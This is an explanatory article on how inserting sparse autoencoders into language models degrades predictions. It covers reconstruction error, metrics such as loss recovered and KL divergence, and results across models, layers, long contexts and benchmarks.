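# How reconstruction error from inserted sparse autoencoders changes a language model's behaviour

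## What happens when a sparse autoencoder is inserted into a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that activity readable. It takes one of the long lists of numbers that the model computes and rewrites it as a sum of a few parts, called features. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to bugs in computer code. Looking at the features doesn't change the model's output, because the model still computes with its original numbers. But some experiments replace those numbers with the SAE's version and let the model continue from there. Because that version is only approximate, the model's predictions change, usually for the worse.

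Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools that, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

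### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which do this in a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B.

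The layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back in. Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, often work in subspaces of the stream with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different layers can pass different information through different parts of the same stream.

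The effect of inserting an SAE depends partly on where it goes. Inserting one trained on the output of a single component, such as the MLP (the feed-forward block inside a layer), disturbs one of the terms that sum to the residual stream. Inserting an SAE on the residual stream itself is a harsher test, because that vector contains everything the earlier layers have added. Once the SAE's reconstruction replaces it at every token, the later layers have no other copy to use.

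### The encoder, the decoder and the training objective

The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because a single entry or neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham and colleagues start from a proposed explanation called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few concepts are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions.

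Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation strength for each feature i from the activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector, cᵢ a learned number, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds the active ones up, starting from a constant vector b:

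x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses, and it is a vector with the same number of dimensions as x.

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following sum small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Templeton and colleagues include the length of dᵢ in the penalty because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

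An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by having fewer internal units than inputs. An SAE can have many more units than inputs. *Position* (2025) explains that it is limited instead by allowing only a small number of them to be nonzero at once. The usual measure of this sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. L0 stayed below 300 in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, even in the one with 34 million features.

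Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly, so training minimises only squared error. A JumpReLU SAE, as described in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), gives each feature its own threshold, below which it stays off. Its training penalises the number of active features rather than their strength. All of these designs still measure reconstruction error as the squared distance between the copy and the original.

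### Why the copy stays inexact

A TopK SAE with k = 64 on GPT-2 small reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of at most 64 features, so each choice of features covers at most a 64-dimensional slice of a 768-dimensional space. There are a huge number of these slices, but together they still leave out almost every point. The SAE can therefore copy the model's activations exactly only if each one really is a sum of 64 or fewer directions and the SAE has found every direction. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the model, but such an SAE is no longer sparse, and sparsity was the reason for building it. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could also copy everything perfectly, but it would explain nothing because it would keep a separate feature for every possible activation.

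The penalty in the original objective also causes error. Suppose some part of x has size s and lies along the unit-length direction of one feature, at right angles to the others. Training then pushes the feature's strength a towards the value that minimises (s − a)² + λa, which is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. So the SAE underestimates every strong component by the same amount and drops the weak ones. Templeton and colleagues list this "shrinkage" as a limitation of their method and believe it significantly harms performance. TopK training avoids shrinkage but still loses the features outside the top k.

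At realistic sparsity, making an SAE larger probably cannot bring its reconstruction error close to zero. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large SAEs, the fit improved substantially once they allowed for a minimum error that extra size does not remove. They had not expected this minimum, and they tentatively suggest that activations contain some structure, or noise, that a short list of features cannot capture.

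### Three ways of using an SAE

The error's effect on the model depends on how the experimenter uses the SAE. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a software library for SAEs, has code for three uses.

When an experimenter uses an SAE only to read activations, the model runs unmodified, so its output is exactly what it would be without the SAE. The experimenter saves the activation x from the chosen layer and passes it through the encoder to find which features are active. Reconstruction error can still mislead the experimenter, because x may contain something that no feature represents.

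The model runs up to the chosen layer, where the SAE computes x̂, its reconstruction of the activation x. x̂ then replaces x, and every later layer works from it. This happens at each token, and attention heads carry information between tokens, so a bad reconstruction at one token can damage a prediction much later in the text.

To **splice in x̂ + e**, the experimenter computes the reconstruction error e during the same run and adds it to the reconstruction x̂. Since x̂ + e = x, the model receives its original activation, and its behaviour stays the same unless someone edits a feature. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet this way, fixing one feature at a chosen value and leaving e unchanged. Circuit diagrams use the same method when they show e as a separate error node.

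The drawback of adding e back is that the model again runs partly on something the SAE does not explain. The sparse features come with names or at least sets of example texts, while e is a dense vector that nobody has interpreted. SAELens can also set e to zero during a run, which turns the third use into the second. Comparing the two outputs shows how much the model relied on the unexplained part.

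### An example with three numbers

Let the activation be x = (3, 1, 0.5) and the reconstruction x̂ = (2.8, 0.9, 0). The error term is e = (0.2, 0.1, 0.5).

The copy is close to x when measured by distance. The squared length of x is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, and that of e is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.30, or 2.9% as much. The effect on later layers depends on which coordinate they read. A layer that reads the first gets 2.8 instead of 3, a loss of about 7%, and may well work almost as before. A layer that reads the third gets 0 instead of 0.5 and loses its whole signal. If the model's next word depended on that signal, the 2.9% error changes that word.

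A different copy, (2.45, 1, 0.5), has practically the same squared error, but all of it is in the first coordinate. The layer that reads the third coordinate now receives the correct value, while the layer that reads the first receives a signal 18% too weak. Which copy is better depends on how the rest of the model uses each coordinate, which the SAE's training doesn't take into account.

In a real transformer, "coordinate" should be replaced with "direction". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates are not special. The arithmetic is the same for any direction that a later layer reads.

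### Measuring distance and measuring behaviour

The standard measure of distance is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect copy scores 0, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 1. The 2.9% above compares the error with the full length of x rather than with its distance from the mean, so it is not an FVU. The two measures can differ greatly. If the mean activation were (3, 1, 0), this token's squared distance from it would be only 0.25, so outputting the mean would give a smaller error than the SAE's 0.30. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which is an FVU of at most 0.35.

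The two common measures of behaviour are cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token, so lower is better. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the rise in this loss when x̂ replaces x the splice cost, and many papers rescale it into a score called loss recovered. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities q are from the original model's probabilities p. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

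KL divergence is a stricter test than cross-entropy loss of whether the spliced model still behaves like the original, because it can detect changes that leave the loss the same. Suppose the original model gives three candidate words the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first word is the true one, both models have the same cross-entropy loss, but the KL divergence between them is about 0.42 (using natural logarithms).

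An SAE's training objective measures distance, but the person who inserts the SAE cares about the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues call their objective "only a proxy" for interpretability. It is also a proxy for faithful behaviour, and it has some use as one. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, squared error and the damage to predictions fall together smoothly as the SAE grows. But the relationship between the two depends on the kind of SAE. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs did less damage to predictions than other designs with the same squared error, which shows the effect from the three-number example in a real model.

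A distance score can also be good even when an SAE reconstructs much of the activation poorly. In many models, a few very large values concentrate most of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that copies that direction well gets an excellent FVU almost regardless of the rest. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

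A model's later layers may be unable to use a reconstruction even if it keeps all the relevant information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a training method meant to ensure that a newly fitted linear readout can recover as much from x̂ as from x, but notes that this does not imply that the original model's later layers can use x̂. The later layers' weights were fixed before the SAE was trained, so they can't adapt to the way x̂ stores information as a new readout can.

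## How much does prediction get worse, and on what scale should the loss be read?

The standard test of how an SAE affects a model's predictions runs the model twice on the same text, once without the SAE and once with it. The weights of both the model and the SAE stay fixed during the test.

1. The experimenter picks a layer that has a trained SAE, and a sample of text that the SAE did not see in training.
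2. The original model reads the sample, which gives its cross-entropy loss, L_original.
3. The model reads the sample again, this time with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x at every token of the chosen layer. This gives a new loss, L_spliced.
4. The experimenter subtracts the original loss from the spliced loss, then computes the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at each position and averages it.

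The subtraction is necessary because the model's loss would be well above zero even with a perfect SAE. Losses here use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

In both runs the model reads existing text, not its own output. The test therefore can't show how errors build up when the spliced model writes a long answer, because each changed word alters the input for all the later ones. An average over ordinary text also doesn't show which abilities get worse, so researchers need task benchmarks to find that out.

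Evaluations differ in the text they use and the length of the sequences. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. *SAEBench* excludes the special tokens that mark the start of a text, its end and padding, because some SAEs were never trained on them. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same kind of text as Gemma 3's training data. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens.

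### Loss recovered and its baseline

Many papers convert the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered. This takes a third run, in which the experimenter sets the activation to zero at every token:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

A score of 1 means the spliced model has the same loss as the original, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. Some scores fall outside this range. *C²R* (2026), which proposes an extra training penalty for SAEs, reports scores of 1 or more for most of the SAEs it tests, so their spliced loss is no higher than the original. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports a negative score at the last layer of Pythia-70M, where the model predicted worse from the reconstruction than from zeros.

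Loss recovered can be high even when inserting the SAE makes a model much worse at prediction. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE inserted and to 13 with the activation set to zero. Loss recovered is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%. But inserting the SAE has cut the probability that the model gives the true next token, taking the geometric average, from about 13.5% to about 5%.

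The score is high because the zeroed model is very bad. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including which token is at each position. The later layers then receive the same vector at every position, so the model makes the same prediction at every point in any text. Its loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability. A model that ignored the text and always predicted each token at its overall frequency in English would still score 50% if its loss were 7.5.

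Mean ablation, a common alternative, replaces every activation with the average activation instead of zero. The later layers then get a vector closer to those they normally receive, so the loss usually rises less and the baseline is harder to beat. If the loss under mean ablation were 8 in the example, the SAE's score would fall from 91% to 83%. Mean ablation also avoids giving a useless SAE a substantial score. An SAE with no active features outputs only its constant vector b, which is typically close to the mean activation. In the example, it would score about 45% on the zero baseline but about 0 on the mean baseline.

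But the mean baseline solves only part of the problem. It gives every token the same vector, so the model still ignores the text, and 83% still sounds generous for a rise in loss from 2 to 3. The score also depends on which text the experimenter averages over.

None of this affects a comparison between two SAEs at the same layer of the same model on the same text. The two ablation losses and the original loss are then constant, so the SAE with the lower spliced loss scores higher whichever baseline is used. But comparisons across models, layers or components can mislead. Zeroing the output of one MLP removes only one of the terms in the residual stream, and might raise the loss from 2 to just 2.3. An SAE that raises it to 2.06 would score 80%, which looks worse than the 91% above even though the loss increases far less.

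### The loss as lost training compute

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, the compute needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as the spliced one. They inserted their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, into GPT-4 five sixths of the way through the network. Loss recovered was 98.2% with the zero baseline, but the spliced GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

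Both figures describe the same result. If GPT-4's original and zeroed losses were 2 and 13 nats, as in the example, a score of 98.2% would mean that the loss rose by about 0.2 nats. That is small compared with the 11-nat gap between the two losses, but it can be a large part of the reduction in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute.

Lowering the loss by a given amount takes more extra training compute when the model is already good. The Pythia models illustrate this well because they all trained on roughly the same amount of text, so their compute is about proportional to their size. Delisle and Tan measured the loss of several unmodified Pythia models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Loss fell by 0.59 nats, from 4.54 to 3.95, between the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. It fell by only 0.22 nats between those with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion, although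 the larger model is about five times the size. A rise of 0.2 nats therefore undoes much less training in a weak model than in a strong one, and neither the raw rise nor loss recovered shows this difference.

The compute scale has drawbacks too. Calculating it takes more than the SAE and the model. It also requires a family of smaller models or a precise curve of loss against compute, and such curves are hard to fit well. The scale also compares two models that probably have different weaknesses. A spliced GPT-4 may still reproduce obscure facts that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned, and may fail at tasks that the smaller model does easily.

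### Is a rise from 3.3 to 3.6 small?

An early set of public SAEs shows how much the judgement of reconstruction quality depends on the scale used. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes twelve SAEs, one for each layer, with about 25,000 features each. The original model's loss was about 3.3. With one SAE inserted, the loss ranged from 3.32 at the first layer to 3.57 at the last, and was near 3.45 at most of the layers in between. L0 ranged from 12 to 71, and the SAEs explained 91% to 99% of the variance. The post calls these reconstruction scores "pretty good".

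The GPT-2 small SAEs were good by the standards of earlier SAEs, but the loss they add is hard to call negligible. At the last layer, loss rises by 0.27 nats, which cuts the average probability of the true next token by about 24%. This rise is larger than the 0.22-nat gap between the Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The comparison with Pythia is rough because the two model families split text into tokens differently and the losses were measured on different texts. GPT-2 small's loss is 3.96 on Delisle and Tan's WikiText sample. There is also no smaller official GPT-2 to compare with.

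Each of these figures also comes from inserting a single SAE. Tracing a computation from feature to feature through the network requires SAEs at several layers at once, and their damage to prediction may add up.

The post itself lists the gap as an important problem to understand. It compares the problem to checking a DNA sequencer. If biologists couldn't put the sequenced DNA back into a bacterium and have it work, they couldn't be sure the sequencer was reading correctly.

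Researchers disagree about how much a higher loss should count against SAEs. Some argue that competitive loss matters only to those who want the SAE to account for everything the model does. Someone who uses a few features to monitor a model, or to explain its behaviour on a narrow task, can accept a worse reconstruction. Others argue that success on a narrow task is weak evidence, because almost any decomposition will reconstruct the activations well on a small enough set of texts. If the SAE's features are the variables the model computes with, they should work across all kinds of text, so a poor loss on general text is a reason to doubt the narrow explanations too. That seems right, but a poor loss doesn't refute those explanations, since an SAE could find some of the model's variables correctly and miss many others.

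### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Delisle and Tan report the rise in loss for nine models. They trained and published their own TopK SAEs, each with 64 active features per token, and inserted them into the residual stream at each model's middle layer. They measured the rise against the original model's loss on the same WikiText sample, without using ablation.

| Model | Layer (of total) | Original loss | Spliced loss | Rise |
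|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 (12) | 3.958 | 4.038 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 3 (6) | 4.540 | 4.716 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 (12) | 3.953 | 4.112 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 (24) | 3.190 | 3.298 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16 (32) | 2.967 | 3.205 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 (32) | 2.725 | 2.814 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 (28) | 2.510 | 2.625 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 (26) | 3.107 | 3.196 | 0.089 |
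| Gemma-2-9B | 21 (42) | 2.884 | 2.965 | 0.080 |

Inserting an SAE raises the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which lowers the average probability of the true next token by 8% to 21%. Pythia-6.9B does worst. With the SAE inserted, its loss is slightly higher than that of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, so one SAE at one layer more than cancels the benefit of a fivefold increase in size.

Pythia-160M's loss rises two thirds as much as GPT-4's, but the rise is equivalent to a much smaller reduction in compute. With the SAE inserted, the model's loss matches that of a model with about 130 million parameters, based on interpolation between the 70M and 160M models on a logarithmic scale of size. In the Gemma 2 family, inserting an SAE into the 9B model raises its loss about a third of the way to that of the 2B model. The equivalent reduction in compute is therefore not always as severe as GPT-4's, at least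 for a single SAE at a middle layer.

These SAEs have four features per activation dimension and were trained on five million tokens, whereas the GPT-2 small SAEs from the earlier post had 32 features per dimension and were trained on 300 million tokens. Larger SAEs with more training would probably do less damage. But these SAEs were tested on the same kind of text they were trained on, which makes the task easier.

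Mendoza-Smith reports loss recovered with the zero baseline, again for residual-stream SAEs with 64 active features. The table gives the results for the ordinary SAEs that a new, more compact design was compared with. Relative error is the length of the error term divided by the length of the activation.

| Model | Layer | Relative error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 0.342 | 94.7% |
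| Pythia-160M | 8 | 0.332 | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.489 | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 0.591 | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 0.568 | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 0.499 | 95.8% |

If zeroing the activation raised each model's loss by 11 nats, as in the example with losses of 2 and 13, the six scores would correspond to loss increases of between 0.19 and 0.70 nats, even though they all sound high. The SAE with the best score, at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, has an error term about half as long as the activation, while the Pythia SAEs have much shorter error terms but lower scores. This may be partly because the models use different directions and partly because zeroing raises the loss more in some models than in others, and the score does not separate these two effects.

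Pythia-70M at layer 3 with 64 active features appears in both tables, with a loss increase of 0.176 nats in one and a score of 94.7% in the other. Checking whether these results agree would require the original loss and the loss with activations zeroed, which were used to compute the score. Even then, the two results come from different SAEs and different texts.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report the rise in loss without an ablation baseline and plot it against L0. The suite has SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models at target L0s of 10 and 100, and for four selected layers of each model at targets of 10, 50 and 150. In the published curves for residual-stream SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, loss rises less with higher L0 and with more features. Across the suite, SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, even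 though the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about the same in all three places.

A good score also has to be reported with its L0, the number of active components per token. *SAEBench* includes a baseline from principal component analysis, which expresses each activation along the directions in which activations vary most. The baseline reconstructs activations perfectly, but only because it keeps about as many active components per token as the activation has dimensions.

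A good score at low L0 also doesn't show that the features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder was frozen at random values while the rest was trained. Their cross-entropy and KL scores were only modestly worse than those of fully trained SAEs, although a modest gap can still mean noticeably worse predictions, because the bottom of the scale is a destroyed model. A version that allowed small adjustments to the decoder directions matched ordinary ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It found that SAEs trained directly on the model's output had cross-entropy scores similar to those of ordinary SAEs but did notably worse on several of the benchmark's other measures, including one that tests whether a specific feature takes over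 cases that a more general one should cover.

### Loss or KL divergence?

The main argument for KL divergence is that two models can have the same loss but make different predictions, as in the earlier example with three candidate words. A loss recovered of 1 or more, as in *C²R*, therefore doesn't mean that the predictions stayed the same. The spliced model may predict some tokens worse and others better, and these changes can cancel in the average loss. They can't cancel in the average KL divergence, because it is never negative at any position.

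One argument against KL divergence is that it penalises an SAE for every change in the model's predictions, including some that don't need explaining. If splicing lowers the probability of the correct word, the SAE has probably lost something the model was using. But when splicing only reshuffles the probabilities of words that were unlikely anyway, the original order of those words may have been close to random, and an SAE arguably should drop randomness.

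The two measures are more closely related than this dispute suggests. Take one context, and let p be the original model's probabilities, q the spliced model's, and r the real frequencies with which each token follows. Averaged over many samples of text,

rise in loss = Σ r log(p/q)

KL divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

The average rise in loss and the KL divergence are the same sum with different weights, and they are equal if the original model's probabilities match the real frequencies. In the three-word example, the loss stayed the same only because the first word happened to be the true one. Over many texts in which the three words follow as often as the original model predicts, the loss would rise by an average of 0.42 nats, which is the KL divergence. Equal loss on a large sample is therefore considerably better evidence that the predictions are unchanged than equal loss on one token, which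 shows little.

Loss and KL divergence can disagree when the original model is wrong. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.9, with 0.05 each for Melbourne and Canberra. With an SAE inserted, it gives Melbourne 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The loss is unchanged because Canberra, the correct answer, still has a probability of 0.05, but the KL divergence is about 2.5 nats. Anyone using the spliced model to find out why the original answers Sydney would be studying a different mistake, because the spliced model answers Melbourne.

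Changes to the probabilities of unlikely words can inflate KL divergence, but less than it first appears, because KL divergence weights each word by its original probability. Suppose that a thousand unlikely words share 10% of the probability, and that splicing in the SAE doubles the probability of half of them, halves that of the others and takes the extra probability proportionally from the likely words. The KL divergence is then about 0.025. That would be nearly a third of the total for an SAE with a divergence of 0.08, but only a small fraction for an SAE that had broken something important, because its total would be much larger.

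KL divergence is better for measuring whether the spliced model still behaves like the original, including when the original is mistaken, while loss is better for measuring whether it still predicts text well. Both can be computed from the same two runs, so reporting both takes almost no extra work.

Scores based on KL divergence have the same problem of scale. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the KL score in the SAEBench suite as 1 minus the ratio of the spliced model's divergence from the original to the zeroed model's divergence from the original. The denominator is again the distance to a model that ignores the text, so the score comes out high for the same reason as loss recovered. Raw KL divergence is also hard to compare across models. A strong model could lose much of its internal computation and still predict common words correctly, so the same divergence may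 mean greater internal damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2.

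## Which texts, tasks and layers suffer most?

An average rise in loss of 0.1 nats can mean that a spliced model predicts every token slightly worse, or that its loss rises by 5 nats on one token in fifty and doesn't change on the rest. If those tokens are names, dates or answers, the second model is useless for many tasks that the first can still do. Researchers split the loss by position in the text, run benchmarks on spliced models and compare layers to find out which case they have.

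### Texts longer than the training texts

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on the twelve public GPT-2 small SAEs discussed above. Those SAEs were trained on 128-token texts, but GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens. Anders and Bloom ran the model on 100,000 tokens of web text in 1,024-token contexts, inserted one SAE at a time and recorded the results separately for each token position.

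The SAEs behaved normally up to position 128. At later positions, the squared error, L0 and loss all rose sharply, so the SAEs used many more features but still produced worse reconstructions. The SAEs at the last layers worked well until about 200 tokens, the one at layer 0 worked well only up to its training length, and those at layers 1 to 4 failed worst.

The same failure showed up in the Children's Book Test, in which a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a noun missing from the next one. GPT-2 small answered 41.9% of 1,000 questions correctly. With an SAE at an early layer it answered almost none correctly, and with one at a late layer it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. An evaluation on 128-token sequences, like the one in SAEBench, can't detect this failure.

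The way GPT-2 represents position is probably part of the cause. The model has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, which it adds to the embedding of the token at that position, and these SAEs were trained only on the first 128 positions. This may be most of the problem at layer 0, where the activation is just the sum of those two vectors. It explains less at later layers, where activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is a small part of them. Anders and Bloom could not rule out that long contexts are harder for any SAE. Later SAEs for Gemma 2 9B make that less likely, because their squared error on 1,024-token texts rises over the early tokens and then levels off.

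SAEs for Gemma 2 add the least loss on formulaic maths problems. They add the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because they were trained mostly on English text. SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raise the loss on the chat version's answers almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version itself. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues still fine-tuned a separate copy of every SAE for the chat models, using those models' answers to real users' prompts.

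### Benchmark scores with an SAE inserted

Anders and Bloom also tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. Without an SAE, the model answered 26.6% correctly. Inserting an SAE at an early layer reduced accuracy slightly, and inserting one at a late layer reduced it noticeably more. Loss did not fully predict accuracy. The SAEs at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss on these passages, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with the one at layer 11.

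Anders and Bloom sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether the original model and the spliced model answered correctly. The SAE's squared error and the rise in loss over the passage each had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, so an experimenter could not have used either to predict which questions the spliced model would still get right. For the same question, an SAE at one layer could make the right answer more likely while an SAE at another layer made it less likely. In a few cases the right answer lost probability but still moved into first place, because the other answers lost more.

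In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) tested three larger models, all from the Gemma 2 family, on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
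| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% |

MMLU and HellaSwag questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. With an SAE inserted, the 2B model loses 21% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and 14% on HellaSwag. The 27B model loses 3% on MMLU and 11% on HellaSwag. The benchmark that suffers more therefore differs between the models, but this may be because each model has its own SAE. Results on TruthfulQA were too noisy to add much.

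These scores are reasonably consistent with the loss comparison. Inserting Delisle and Tan's SAE raised Gemma-2-9B's loss about a third of the way to the 2B model's. In Chen and colleagues' test, which used a different SAE, the 9B model's score fell 28% of the way to the 2B model's on MMLU and 47% of the way on HellaSwag.

A model can also fail at its task even when the SAE's loss recovered is fairly good. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs in a model that answers questions about images, and their loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of SAEs in text-only models. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions only at image tokens lowered accuracy slightly, but replacing them at every token reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

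### Several SAEs at once

A second inserted SAE receives activations that the first has already altered, so testing it differs from testing a single SAE at that layer. Anders and Bloom measured this effect in GPT-2 small by inserting an SAE at one layer and checking how well each later layer's SAE could reconstruct the activations it received. They used only the first 100 tokens of each text to keep the failure on long texts from affecting the result.

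When one SAE was inserted, SAEs at later layers tended to have a larger squared error than on unaltered activations, and most also used more features. The layer 9 SAE got worse wherever the first SAE was inserted, and the layer 3 SAE did particularly badly when the first was at layer 2. Anders and Bloom didn't know why, but they suggested that layer 9 might do something essential that all the earlier SAEs miss.

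Chen and colleagues inserted up to fifteen SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B. With three, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the loss was 3.55 nats. With five, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, it was almost 10 nats, which is worse than ignoring the text and predicting each token at its overall frequency. With seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, it was only 7.83 nats. The choice of layers may explain some of this drop, since the sets of five and seven share only layers 12 and 24. Layer 30 is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher loss with five SAEs, because the set of three also includes it.

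There is no reason to expect the damage to add up neatly. Suppose that one SAE changes the model's final output scores by a small vector d₁ and another changes them by d₂. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately ½ dᵀHd, where H is a matrix that depends on the original probabilities. With both changes present,

KL(d₁ + d₂) ≈ KL(d₁) + KL(d₂) + d₁ᵀHd₂

If the two SAEs shift the outputs in the same way, the last term is positive and the total is four times the damage of one, but if they shift the outputs in opposite ways, the errors partly cancel. The damage from each adds up only when the last term is zero. This assumes that the second SAE makes the same error as it would alone, which Anders and Bloom's test contradicts. The approximation also fails for large changes, and if the model already predicts the text badly, a second SAE may not make it much worse. Researchers who trace circuits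 through many layers usually avoid the problem by adding the error terms back.

### A guarantee based on the spliced model

All these results come from samples of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether measurements of a spliced model can support a guarantee about the original one. They first run 2.24 million tokens of calibration text through the model and the SAE, keeping the 64 strongest features at each token. The features that turn up at least once form a pool, G. Then they take N new texts of 32 tokens each and show that, with 95% probability,

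R(M) ≤ R̂(h_G) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + s

- R(M) is the original model's expected loss on text of this kind.
- R̂(h_G), the proxy risk, is the average loss of the spliced model when its SAE may use only features from the pool.
- ε̂, the reconstruction loss gap, is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a text and the spliced model's.
- η̂ is the share of new texts that need a feature missing from the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that any two models can have on one text.
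- s covers the risk that the N texts are unrepresentative. It equals 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N), with δ = 0.05, and shrinks as N grows.

The reasoning is short. The original model's loss can't exceed the spliced model's by more than the gap between them. Limiting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless a text needs a missing feature, and for those texts the bound assumes the worst possible change, Δ. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess, so that no token ever has a probability of zero. This adds up to one bit to each loss. (They measure in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

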